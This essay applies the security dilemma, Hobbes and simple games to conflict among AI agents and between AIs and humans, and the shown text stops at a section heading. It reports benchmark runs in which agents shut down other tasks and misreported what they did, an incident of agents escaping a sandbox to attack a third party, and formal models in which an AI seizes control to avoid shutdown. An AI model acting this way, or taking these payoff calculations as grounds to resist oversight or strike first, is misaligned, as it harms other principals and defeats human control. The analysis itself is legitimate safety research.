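# Security dilemmas and preemptive strikes among AI agents

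## What a security dilemma is, and what it would mean between AI agents

A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The idea comes from international relations, where the parties are states. One country builds up its army for protection, its neighbour cannot tell whether the army is meant for defence or attack, and the neighbour arms in turn. Both end up poorer and more frightened, although neither wanted a fight. In the worst case, one attacks because it fears the other is about to. Researchers now ask whether the same thing could happen between AI agents. An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act on the world, including on other agents. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

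### Two agents on one cluster

Suppose that two teams share a computing cluster and that each has an agent to run its jobs. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, gives competing teams on a shared cluster as one of its basic cases. Suppose also that both agents have administrator rights, so either could stop the other's jobs or cancel its login, though neither wants to. The first agent, worried about a long training run, takes the sensible precaution of moving its jobs behind permissions that the second agent can't touch. The first agent can still stop the second agent's jobs, but the second can no longer stop the first's. The second agent might wait, or it might cancel the first agent's login while it still can. If the first agent foresees this, it has a reason to act sooner.

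Current agents already do something close to the hostile half of that story. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 cases in which an agent needs something that a running task already holds, such as a graphics processor, a file lock or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own job and broke the existing one. The rate ranged from about 25% to 61%, depending on the combination of model and surrounding software. In one run, GPT-5.5 was told to start a training job, found a live service on the processor, shut it down and reported only that training was under way. Agents mostly did this knowingly. They explicitly recognised the conflict in about 65% of runs, and deliberately interfered in more than two thirds of those. Adding a sentence that asked them to leave existing work alone lowered the rate of broken tasks only to 38.2%.

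Xie and colleagues describe these as stress tests in a sandbox, which give no estimate of how often such things happen in ordinary use. There is a bigger gap for present purposes. The task that lost out was an ordinary program that could not hit back, and the agent took what it needed because that was convenient. Nobody was afraid of anybody. (Computer scientists call this kind of seizure "preemption", which has nothing to do with the preemptive strikes discussed below.)

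### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the problem to anarchy, by which he meant groups living side by side with no higher authority able to enforce rules on all of them. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. A group in this situation worries about attack, so it gathers power to protect itself from the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and since no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition continues.

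The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament at about the same time. His lecture *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, published in 1950, discusses how historians see a war long after passions have cooled. They often find that each side was half right and that a "terrible predicament" had brought them into conflict.

The two accounts differ over the cause, as Booth and Wheeler show in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008). Herz argues that fear creates a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield blames people's inability to enter into the fear they inspire in others. A government knows that it means no harm and so cannot see why its neighbour is arming. Booth and Wheeler add that weapons are ambiguous. A shield looks defensive until its owner also has a sword. Russian and Chinese planners have seen American missile defence this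 way, because it would let the United States strike first and blunt the retaliation. The new permissions on the cluster are ambiguous in the same way.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the concept its standard form. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he contrasted householders, who can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, with Britain, which needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, though any navy large enough to do that could also raid a coast or cut off a colony. Similarly, an AI agent can encrypt its own files without threatening other agents, but if it takes sole administrator rights over a shared machine to protect itself, it can also use those rights against them. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether defence can be distinguished from offence and on which has the advantage. Researchers still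 dispute whether attackers or defenders have the advantage among AI systems, according to Schroeder de Witt's *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

Booth and Wheeler use the term more narrowly than Jervis, to mean a two-step choice in which a party must first interpret the other's moves and then decide whether to deter or reassure. They use "security paradox" for the outcome in which parties that seek only safety make each other less safe. In their view, a party that has already concluded that the other is a definite threat faces a strategic challenge, not a dilemma. The wider usage has stuck, but it is useful to keep the two steps apart because the second agent on the cluster can misread the change of permissions, or read it correctly and still respond badly.

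### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A party strikes preemptively when it expects the other side to attack very soon, and preventively when it expects the other side to be stronger later. The second agent acts preemptively if it cancels its neighbour's login because it has seen the neighbour preparing to do the same. It acts preventively if it has seen no such preparation but learns that the other team will get twice the hardware next month, and cancels the login while the two are still equal.

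Preemptive and preventive strikes also call for different remedies. Preemption rests on a belief that the other side is about to attack, and good evidence can correct that belief if it is wrong. A preventive strike can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly, because a rival that is peaceful today may not stay that way. Jervis pointed out that decision makers cannot bind their successors, since minds change and new leaders come to power. An agent's principal can swap the underlying model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, so a promise from today's agent may be even less reliable than a government's.

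### Three games

Game theorists simplify situations like these to two players with two moves each, which here are holding back and striking. In the tables below, 4 is an agent's best outcome and 1 its worst, and the first number in each cell is for the agent choosing the row.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking a peaceful rival is the best outcome of all:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other holds back | Other strikes |
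|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Strike | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by this ordering. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets more by striking: 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the other strikes. Both therefore strike and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. An agent would gain by attacking even if it felt perfectly safe, so fear isn't necessary for this outcome.

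The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag. One who runs off after a hare gets a smaller meal and ruins the hunt for the rest. Translated into strikes, and with Jervis's ranking of the outcomes, it looks like this:

| Stag Hunt | Other holds back | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Strike | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Peace is now every agent's first choice. An agent does best to hold back if it expects peace (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), but to strike if it expects an attack (2 rather than 1).

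A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player would gain by changing its own move alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, in which both players strike. If neither player chooses at random, the Stag Hunt has two, one in which both hold back and one in which both strike. Peace and war can therefore both be stable between the same two agents with the same preferences, depending on what each expects the other to do. An agent in a Stag Hunt may strike because it expects the other to strike, without being malicious or confused.

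How much trust peace requires depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their ranking. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives a hunter 3 for a hare whatever the others do, 4 for a shared stag and 0 for hunting the stag alone. A hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to desert as to stay expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he hunts the hare. He expects more from the stag only if he is more than three quarters sure that his partner will stay. This uncertainty, which remains even when both sides would prefer peace, is called strategic risk. Talking about it can make it worse because, as Jervis observed, a hunter who voices his suspicions makes the others more likely to expect him to defect, and so more likely to defect themselves.

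The third game is Chicken, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* presents alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma as a basic strategic problem. In the usual story, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | Other holds back | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Strike | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual attack is the worst result for both agents, so an agent that is certain the other will strike should yield. In each of the two equilibria, one side yields, and *Evolutionary game theory and the rationalist behaviorist controversy* explains that reasoning alone does not settle which. Each side therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never yield.

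*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma for capability races, Chicken for brinkmanship and the Stag Hunt for the adoption of safe practices. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a standoff between human authorities and a very capable AI as an assurance game, another name for the Stag Hunt. The humans can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Both peace and mutual attack are equilibria.

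A Prisoner's Dilemma can also become a Stag Hunt when it is repeated. Skyrms uses the payoffs in the first table and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Some agents, the aggressors, always strike. Others hold back until the other side strikes, then strike in every later round. Two agents of the second kind earn 3 a round, for an average total of 7.5. An aggressor that meets one of them earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 7. Two aggressors average 5 each, and an agent that holds back at first against an aggressor averages 4. Each agent therefore does best by matching the other's strategy, which makes the repeated game a Stag Hunt. With these payoffs, this happens whenever the chance of another round is above one half. The argument is weaker for AI agents because it assumes that the victim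 of the first strike survives to punish the attacker in the next round.

### What an attack on an agent is

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) defines attack in a way that applies to software as well as to soldiers and cities. An attack is an attempt to remove another's capacity, and capacity is the potential to remove the capacity of others. It includes weapons, but also a warning that would lead someone else to strike. An agent is "ended" when it can no longer make decisions or when its decisions no longer matter.

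An agent's capacity consists of its access to systems, its computing power, the credentials that identify it to others, its data and its running copies. An agent without access can still reason and perhaps alert its principal. Without computing power it stops, though a stored copy may start again elsewhere. Without credentials it can send messages, but others have no reason to believe them. Lost data may take a day's work to replace, or may be impossible to rebuild. Only the loss of every copy, including stored ones, resembles death. Under Dam's second condition, an agent also comes to an end when nobody acts on its output any more, even if it keeps running undisturbed.

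Defence is whatever makes such losses less likely or less severe. Retaliation is inflicting a loss in return, whether the victim, a surviving copy or the principal does it. A disarming strike is an attack that removes the victim's ability to defend itself or hit back. In software, one act can fit several of these definitions. An agent that cancels a neighbour's credentials is defending itself if the neighbour has been intruding; otherwise it is attacking. If those credentials were the neighbour's only means of retaliating, cancelling them also disarms it.

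Much of the damage agents can do to each other is reversible, so they may be more willing to inflict it. In the ClashBench runs, one agent paused another task's workers to free up processing power, called this "less destructive" than the alternative, and resumed them later. But an agent paused for an hour during a dispute may lose everything else in that time.

Dam also distinguishes three things an agent can do once it has located another: strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. The two-by-two games combine the last two options. This simplification matters because two agents that leave each other alone gain less than two that work together.

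AI agents can already harm organisations other than the one running them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analyses a July 2026 incident in which agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox onto the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Hugging Face was a third party to the test, so the case is evidence of how far agents can reach and how readily they join an attack, but it is little evidence of whether they attack out of fear.

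### Many principals and no enforcer

Operating systems have long settled conflicts over resources inside one computer by allocating processor time and memory under rules that programs do not control. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that this suits agents poorly because they have goals, and the allocation determines whether they reach them. A guard can still police agents on a single machine. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes one that checks who owns a running task before letting a newcomer displace it, and that first looks for a limit, an alternative or a wait that would let both finish. Within that machine, such a guard is a sovereign, an enforcer strong enough to stop or punish any party that attacks another. Thomas Hobbes thought that people who fear one another cannot have peace without one.

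No single authority controls agents that belong to different organisations. Qian and colleagues call a group of agents "multi-principal" when independent principals each have at least one agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. In their example, two engineers, Alice and Bob, have agents that edit the same login code at the same time, one to fix a bug and the other to remove duplication. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither engineer can overrule the other's agent, so a dispute can end only if the two sides agree or accept an arbiter. Alice and Bob presumably share a manager who could arbitrate. Two rival companies can go to court, but that takes months, and two governments have even less recourse. Anarchy between agents is therefore a matter of degree, and it increases as agents act faster than any court or manager can respond.

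Making agents loyal to their principals does not remove the security dilemma. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) expects agents that are even moderately aligned with their owners to compete as well as cooperate, much as people do, and warns that delegation may increase the speed and scale of conflict. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that each rationally pursue their own goals can produce a result that harms everyone, and this can arise from an agent's behaviour at run time without its principal specifying it or even knowing of it. The hard version of the problem assumes many capable agents that work as intended and serve their own principals faithfully, with no enforcer over them all.

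Unlike the groups Herz had in mind, such agents can act within seconds and may be able to predict one another, by simulation, by inspecting each other's code, or because they run on the same model. Predicting one another could reduce fear or increase it. If Butterfield was right that the problem is each side's blindness to the other's fear, agents that can read one another should be less blind than any two governments have been. If Herz was right, reading helps less, because a rival that is sincerely peaceful now may soon get new instructions, and nobody could punish it for following them. The effect of speed is also unclear. An agent that can answer an attack within seconds has less need to strike first, but only if the attack leaves it running.

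## Hobbes's argument that mutual fear calls for a sovereign

The best-known argument that people will attack each other out of fear, even when they would rather not, comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people with no power above them strong enough to "keep them all in awe" would live in a state of war, and that only a sovereign could end it. He was writing about people with bodies and farms, just after a civil war in his own country, so each step of the argument needs checking before anyone applies it to AI agents.

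### The argument step by step

Most of it is in chapter 13, and it runs roughly like this:

1. People are roughly equal in body and mind. Some are stronger, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger.
2. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, and what they want is scarce. Sometimes two people want a thing that only one can have.
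3. Those two compete. They become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other.
4. This breeds "diffidence", Hobbes's word for distrust. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to come in force and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty. The invader is then in the same danger from the next one.
5. The most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation": mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat.
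6. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Those who would be content with a modest share can't survive for long by defence alone, so they have to expand too.
7. People also fight for glory. They want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and they answer contempt with violence.
8. Without a common power, all this amounts to war. War here means a known readiness to fight, even on days when nobody is fighting, much as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days.
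9. Everyone would do better to give up the right to attack, provided that the others do so too. Promises aren't enough, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". They bind only when people fear the consequences of breaking them, so there must be a sovereign to fear.

Hobbes says that competition makes people invade for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety and glory for reputation. Even if nobody cared about gain or reputation, people could still hurt one another, defence would still be unreliable, they would still doubt one another's intentions, and no power would stand above them. Someone who would happily leave a neighbour alone might then strike for fear of being struck first.

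The fear argument therefore works even if no one is greedy, as long as people can't rule out that others are. If everyone wanted only safety, and knew this about each other, they would have little reason to strike first. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, diffidence (distrust of others) is also the most convenient cause of war for Hobbes's argument, because a state can greatly reduce people's fear of their neighbours.

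### Which game Hobbes was describing

Philosophers have argued for decades over which game best describes Hobbes's state of nature. David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), modelled it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that this makes everyone an aggressor, since each player would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live in peace with him. But Hobbes wrote of people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". Fear also plays no part in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better by attacking whatever the other does.

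Gregory Kavka read Hobbes's state of nature as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which reputation matters. If the players know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to hold back in that round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Jean Hampton supposed that there is no known last round. Rational players can then keep the peace, so she had to blame war on short-sighted players who fail to see that they will meet again. But Hobbes thought anticipation was reasonable. A game with no known end also has so many equilibria that it predicts neither war nor peace.

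*Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Michael Moehler, 2009) uses the Stag Hunt, in which distrust is the main obstacle to peace. But peace is also an equilibrium of that game, so Hobbes would not have shown that war must come. Hun Chung tried to solve this problem in 2015 with a game in which each player is unsure whether the other is a moderate or a "dominator", who prefers conquest to peace. War is then the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators, or if people value their own lives arbitrarily highly. Schaefer and Sohn reject the second condition because Hobbes himself allowed that pain can make death welcome.

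Schaefer and Sohn offer a model in which war occurs without any dominators. The players care how their holdings compare with other people's, and don't know how much the others care about this. Trust unravels until everyone attacks. Schaefer and Sohn think this is closer to Hobbes, and it may be, but a concern with relative standing looks a lot like what he called glory. None of these readings derives inevitable war from fear alone. Gauthier adds greed, Hampton adds short-sightedness, Chung adds aggressors, and Schaefer and Sohn add rivalry. Without its addition, each becomes a Stag Hunt, where peace and war are both possible.

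### How a few aggressors can spoil it for everyone

Real populations are mixed. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, modelled moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, alongside dominators, who most want to exploit the cooperation of others. His players don't know one another's preferences or work out an equilibrium in advance. They meet repeatedly and adjust to what happens to them. Some populations settled into peace and others into war, depending on where they started, but even a small percentage of dominators was liable to lead to war for everyone.

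Suppose, for example, that 100 agents differ only in how nervous they are. One is a dominator and always strikes. The most nervous moderate strikes once it has seen one attacker, the next once it has seen two, the next once it has seen three, and so on. All 100 end up striking, although 99 of them wanted peace. If the second most nervous moderate instead waits until it has seen three attackers, only two agents strike and the other 98 stay peaceful. Whether a few aggressors start a general war can therefore depend on how nervousness is distributed among the moderates, which nobody is likely to know beforehand.

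Among AI agents, a dominator could be an ordinary agent whose principal told it to win at any cost, and with enough principals, some will do that. Vanderschraaf's players, however, meet without knowing how the others have behaved before. Moderates that could recognise past attackers and shun only those would have much less reason to attack one another.

### Locke, Nozick and the sovereign as a threat

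John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690) that a law of nature binds people even when they have no government. In his view, this law forbids anyone to harm another's life, health, liberty or possessions, and everyone has the right to punish offenders. He thought people need a government because they are biased judges in their own disputes.

Whether this answers Hobbes depends on whether people obey the law of nature when doing so is against their interests. This also matters for the games. Eggers, in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, grants that game theory could mislead about Hobbes's people if unconditional duties bound them, though few scholars read Hobbes that way. AI developers can at least try to build such duties into their agents. None of the games above describes an agent that will not attack first, whatever the payoff. Such an agent still has to convince others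 that it won't attack first, and it needs some way to punish or repel attackers, since, as Hobbes warned, a man who disarms alone exposes himself "to prey".

Robert Nozick started from Locke in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people joining protective associations that defend their members and settle their quarrels. When associations clash, either one wins or they agree on a way to arbitrate. Eventually one dominates each territory and becomes something like a state, without anyone planning it. A cloud provider that guards its customers' agents and arbitrates between them would be such an association. But the associations start out in anarchy with one another. Nozick's argument assumes they will find repeated battles too damaging, which is less plausible if one of them can win with a single disarming strike.

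Nozick also asked why a country may strike preemptively but not preventively. He answered that nobody may forbid an act that is harmless unless the actor later makes a further decision to do wrong, except when the act is already part of a plan to do that wrong. By this rule, the agent in the earlier example may not cancel its neighbour's login just because the neighbour has locked down its jobs. The rule is harder to apply when the further decision is already written into an agent's code or instructions and depends on a trigger that outsiders can't see. It also doesn't ensure that agents will follow it, so Hobbes could accept the rule and still ask who will enforce it.

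A weakness of Hobbes's remedy is that a sovereign strong enough to disarm every attacker can also disarm everyone else. Locke mocked the idea as escaping polecats and foxes only to be eaten by lions. Hobbes accepted this risk because he thought civil war was worse.

Hobbes also made a concession that is hard to reconcile with his argument. He wrote that kings stand towards each other like gladiators, with weapons pointing and eyes fixed on one another. Yet he said this does not bring the misery of the state of nature, because kings protect the work of their subjects. So some parties can live tolerably well without a sovereign over them. Part of the reason may be that a king behind his forts is harder to kill than a man asleep in his house.

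### How the premises fare for AI agents

Agents are less equal than people. One company may run thousands of agents on the best available model while its rival runs a few on a cheap one. *The state of nature*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, compares such a mismatch to the United States and Canada, which have no serious prospect of war because one side is so dominant. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength, which plainly isn't true of agents built on different models. But his case for equal strength was only that the weakest can kill the strongest, and a leaked administrator password can give a very weak agent that power. This argument fits agents that share a cluster much better than agents in separate, well-guarded companies.

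A person has one body and has to sleep, but an agent may have copies running elsewhere, so destroying one copy achieves less. Copying also makes it unclear which agents count as separate parties. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best seen as a single decision maker. Such copies would have no reason to fear one another, but two copies of one model that work for rival companies still would, because they have different instructions.

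Scarcity applies to AI agents, as the fights over graphics processors in ClashBench showed. Fear of death need not apply, since an agent doesn't have to value its own survival. But an agent can't finish a job after being shut down, which gives it a reason to resist unless its training or instructions tell it to accept being stopped. Glory applies to agents rewarded for beating other agents, in trading or bidding for example, because they care about relative standing in the way that makes trust unravel in Schaefer and Sohn's model.

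The largest difference between AI agents and Hobbes's people is that agents have principals. Hobbes's people answer to nobody, whereas an agent's owner can call it off, apologise or pay compensation. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law treats AI systems as property and enforces the owner's rights against people who interfere. An agent that wrecks a competitor's agent could therefore get its own principal sued. The courts thus act as a sort of indirect sovereign, and they probably do much to restrain most commercial agents. They are less effective when the victim can't tell who attacked or when the gain from attacking exceeds any damages.

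### Humans and AIs in the state of nature

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, apply Hobbes's argument to humans and misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with people's. They treat each side as a single player that can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gets more by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack.

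Salib and Goldstein assume in their payoffs that attackers have the advantage and that a winner takes the resources the loser would have used. The law also lets a company replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, which the company will want to do, so the AI has little to lose by fighting. Greed alone is enough reason to attack under these payoffs, since even an AI that was certain humans would leave it alone would do better by attacking, as would humans facing a harmless AI. Salib and Goldstein allow that a Stag Hunt or Chicken could also fit, but they chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape.

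Their remedy isn't a stronger sovereign, because threatening an AI with punishment achieves little if it already expects deletion. A simple right not to be deleted doesn't reliably help either. It could work if it raised the payoff of a peaceful but exploited AI from 0 to 1,500 while humans still got 3,500 from exploiting it. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000. But if a lone attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could work, because giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. Humans could also repeal the right later, and the AI would know that.

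Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But many small trades could make peace worth more than conquest, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. With their original numbers, if an attack still brought 5,000, trade would have to raise each side's payoff from peace above 5,000. A sovereign is still needed, because a court has to enforce the small contracts, but it no longer has to be strong enough to stop an attack meant to destroy the other side. The scheme fails for an AI so powerful that it could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade.

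Fear plays a much larger part in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, where Denis Saklakov models one AI and one human authority. At each step, the running AI earns a reward *r*, and humans shut it down with probability *p*. It values a reward one step later γ times as much, where γ is below 1 and measures patience. If it never fights, its expected total reward is *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it seizes control at once, it loses *C*, gives up one step's reward and then runs forever with no risk of shutdown, for a total of γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*.

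With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, peace is worth about 50 steps of reward, and a takeover is worth about 99 minus the reward lost in fighting. The AI therefore fights if it would lose less than about 49 steps of reward by doing so. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, fights only if it would lose less than about 3.7 steps.

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because humans who see this will shut it down first. But in the formulas, if the risk of shutdown, *p*, is zero, fighting leaves the AI worse off by exactly *r* + *C*. The AI gains only safety from a takeover, so its hostility comes entirely from the risk of shutdown, a nearly pure case of what Hobbes called diffidence. Saklakov keeps the AI's incentive to fight fixed while the humans decide whether to trust it, but real trust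 would lower *p* and could remove that incentive.

The trust would have to be almost complete, though. If γ is 0.99 and a takeover means losing one step of reward, the AI fights when the risk of shutdown is above roughly 1 in 5,000 at each step. Takeovers also never fail in the model, which makes fighting look better than it is. For several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that a single one with a reason to seize power could draw the rest into conflict. Vanderschraaf's dominators suggest how this might happen.

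### One superintelligence or many

If the problem is anarchy, a single AI far more capable than all others might seem to solve it. It would have no rival to fear and could stop anyone else from attacking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AI to match people across most work will be the only one that matters, because its copies could act as one and it might draw investment away from competitors.

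The standard objection, from Locke, is that a sovereign can be more dangerous than the people it protects its subjects from. This is more worrying with a singleton, since people have overthrown kings but might have no way to overthrow a singleton. The prospect of a singleton can also start the war that a sovereign is meant to prevent. Hobbes described anticipation as mastering others until no power is left that could endanger you, and if it succeeds, the result is a singleton. If several developers or governments expect one system to end up on top, each has a reason to make sure it is theirs and to move early. This second objection doesn't apply if the parties set up a common enforcer by agreement, but then they must trust one another enough to agree.

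The case for many AIs assumes that moderate agents can survive by defence alone. Hobbes denied this when he wrote that moderate people could not survive "by standing only on their defence", but they can if defence is easy enough. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that decentralised societies do best where defence has the advantage, and gave mountainous Switzerland as an example.

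If an attacker needs three units of computing power to break what one unit protects, an agent is safe until its enemies together use more than three times as much as it does. It therefore has little reason to strike first. If the ratio is reversed, an enemy with slightly more than a third of the agent's computing power can destroy it. Small agents then become dangerous to large ones, as Hobbes said the weakest can kill the strongest, and his case for a sovereign gets much stronger. The ratio could also vary by type of attack, so agents might need a sovereign to protect their shared machines but not their files.

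## Two explanations of conflict: spirals of fear and failures of deterrence

An agent with no sovereign to protect it can threaten a rival that worries it, or make concessions to calm it down. A threat may frighten a rival that only wanted to be safe, and a concession may encourage one that wants more. Jervis described a model of conflict for each of these mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, wars come from threats that frighten the other side, while in the deterrence model they come from concessions that look like weakness.

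### The two models side by side

In the spiral model, both sides mostly want to be safe. One punishes the other, expecting better behaviour. The other becomes frightened or angry and hits back, so the first decides it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand. Its rival gives way to keep the peace, so the expansionist concludes that threats work and demands more. When the rival stands firm, the expansionist doesn't believe the rival is serious, goes too far and starts a war.

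A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), compares the two roughly like this:

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | Mainly safety | Expansion |
| Effect of a threat | The rival becomes more hostile | The rival backs down |
| Effect of a concession | The rival calms down | The rival demands more |
| Advice | Conciliate | Stand firm |

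Applying the wrong model makes things worse. Jervis cites British leaders in the 1930s, whose view of how the First World War began led them to think Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. They tried conciliation, which might have worked with a Germany that was content with its borders, but it helped Hitler.

An exchange in the US Senate in 1949 shows the opposite mistake. Senator Tom Connally asked the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, whether only countries planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed and quoted the Bible, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Someone who reasons like this will take a frightened rival's objections as proof of guilt. According to the MIT handout, people do this because they overlook their own aggressiveness, believe circumstances forced it on them, and assume the other side knows this.

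The handout also lists some ways to tell which model fits. It matters both whether the rival is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. An aggressor that knows it is one will see a concession as weakness, while one that sincerely thinks it is defending itself may be safer to appease. Conceding a fair claim is less risky than conceding an unfair one, because it sets a narrower precedent. A strong rival is more likely than a weak one to think that its threats produced the concession.

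The last test is whether the concession makes the rival stronger, and it applies directly to AI agents. An agent that gives up a meeting room for an hour loses only that hour's use of the room. If it gives up administrator rights or half of a computing cluster, the rival may be able to take by force what it previously had to ask for.

Some rivals fit neither model. Glaser's *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) drew attention to states that are both greedy and insecure. Threats make these states more afraid, and concessions encourage them to demand more. The obvious answer is a defence that can't also be used to attack, if one exists, because it denies the rival any gain without frightening it.

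Glaser also warned against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory in general. The model assumes the rival is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender and knows the defender is peaceful. It also assumes the rival treats concessions as weakness and expects a defender who yields on one issue to yield on others. Someone could reject all of these assumptions and still think a believable threat of retaliation sometimes prevents an attack.

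### Spirals without mistakes

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that even agents that reason well might fall into spirals. In his model, a military build-up can make a rival more suspicious even if nobody is biased.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour is greedy. Greedy neighbours always arm, and half of the harmless ones arm because they feel threatened. Out of 100 such neighbours, 20 greedy ones and 40 harmless ones will arm. So if the neighbour arms, the agent should raise its estimate that the neighbour is greedy from 20% to 33%. If the neighbour is in fact harmless, the agent has become more afraid of it without making any error, and may arm in turn.

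How suspicious an agent should become when its neighbour arms depends on whether it thinks the neighbour feels threatened. If it is certain that the neighbour does, its estimate that the neighbour is greedy should stay at 20%, because any neighbour would arm. If it is certain that the neighbour feels safe, only greed can explain the arming, and the estimate should jump to 100%. Acheson reasoned this way. Glaser notes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that suspicion can grow without such certainty, as long as each side thinks there is some chance that the other feels safe.

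Some scholars use "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception and treat conflicts that come from competition for security separately, as another MIT OpenCourseWare handout does. The distinction matters for agents that can predict each other. In the example above, an agent that understood exactly how frightened its neighbour was would not become more suspicious. But the two might still arm, because each could still hurt the other and neither could promise to stay peaceful.

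### Jervis's four worlds

How much damage such suspicion does depends on Jervis's two conditions: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether the two look different. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but everyone may be able to feel safe enough |
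| Attack and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous world, a peaceful state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and attacking is the best way to protect what it has. A false belief that attack is easy can be as dangerous as a true one. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to this world, mostly because its leaders expected whoever moved first to win quickly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage, and if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

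If attack has the advantage but looks different from defence, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons, and an aggressor reveals itself by buying offensive ones. The peaceful state still has to watch closely, and it may strike first if the advantage is large enough. If defence has the advantage but looks like attack, states will frighten one another somewhat, but each can react slowly without much risk. Jervis thought most of history fit this second case.

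In his example of a doubly stable world, both superpowers kept their nuclear missiles on submarines. Those missiles could destroy cities in retaliation but were of little use against other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many missiles as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

Two agents with administrator rights over the same cluster seem to be in the doubly dangerous world, because they can use the same rights for defence and attack. Agents inside separate company networks are probably better off, but even there, searching for security flaws can serve either purpose, because an agent that finds a flaw in widely used software can fix its own copy or break into everyone else's.

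### Richardson's arms race

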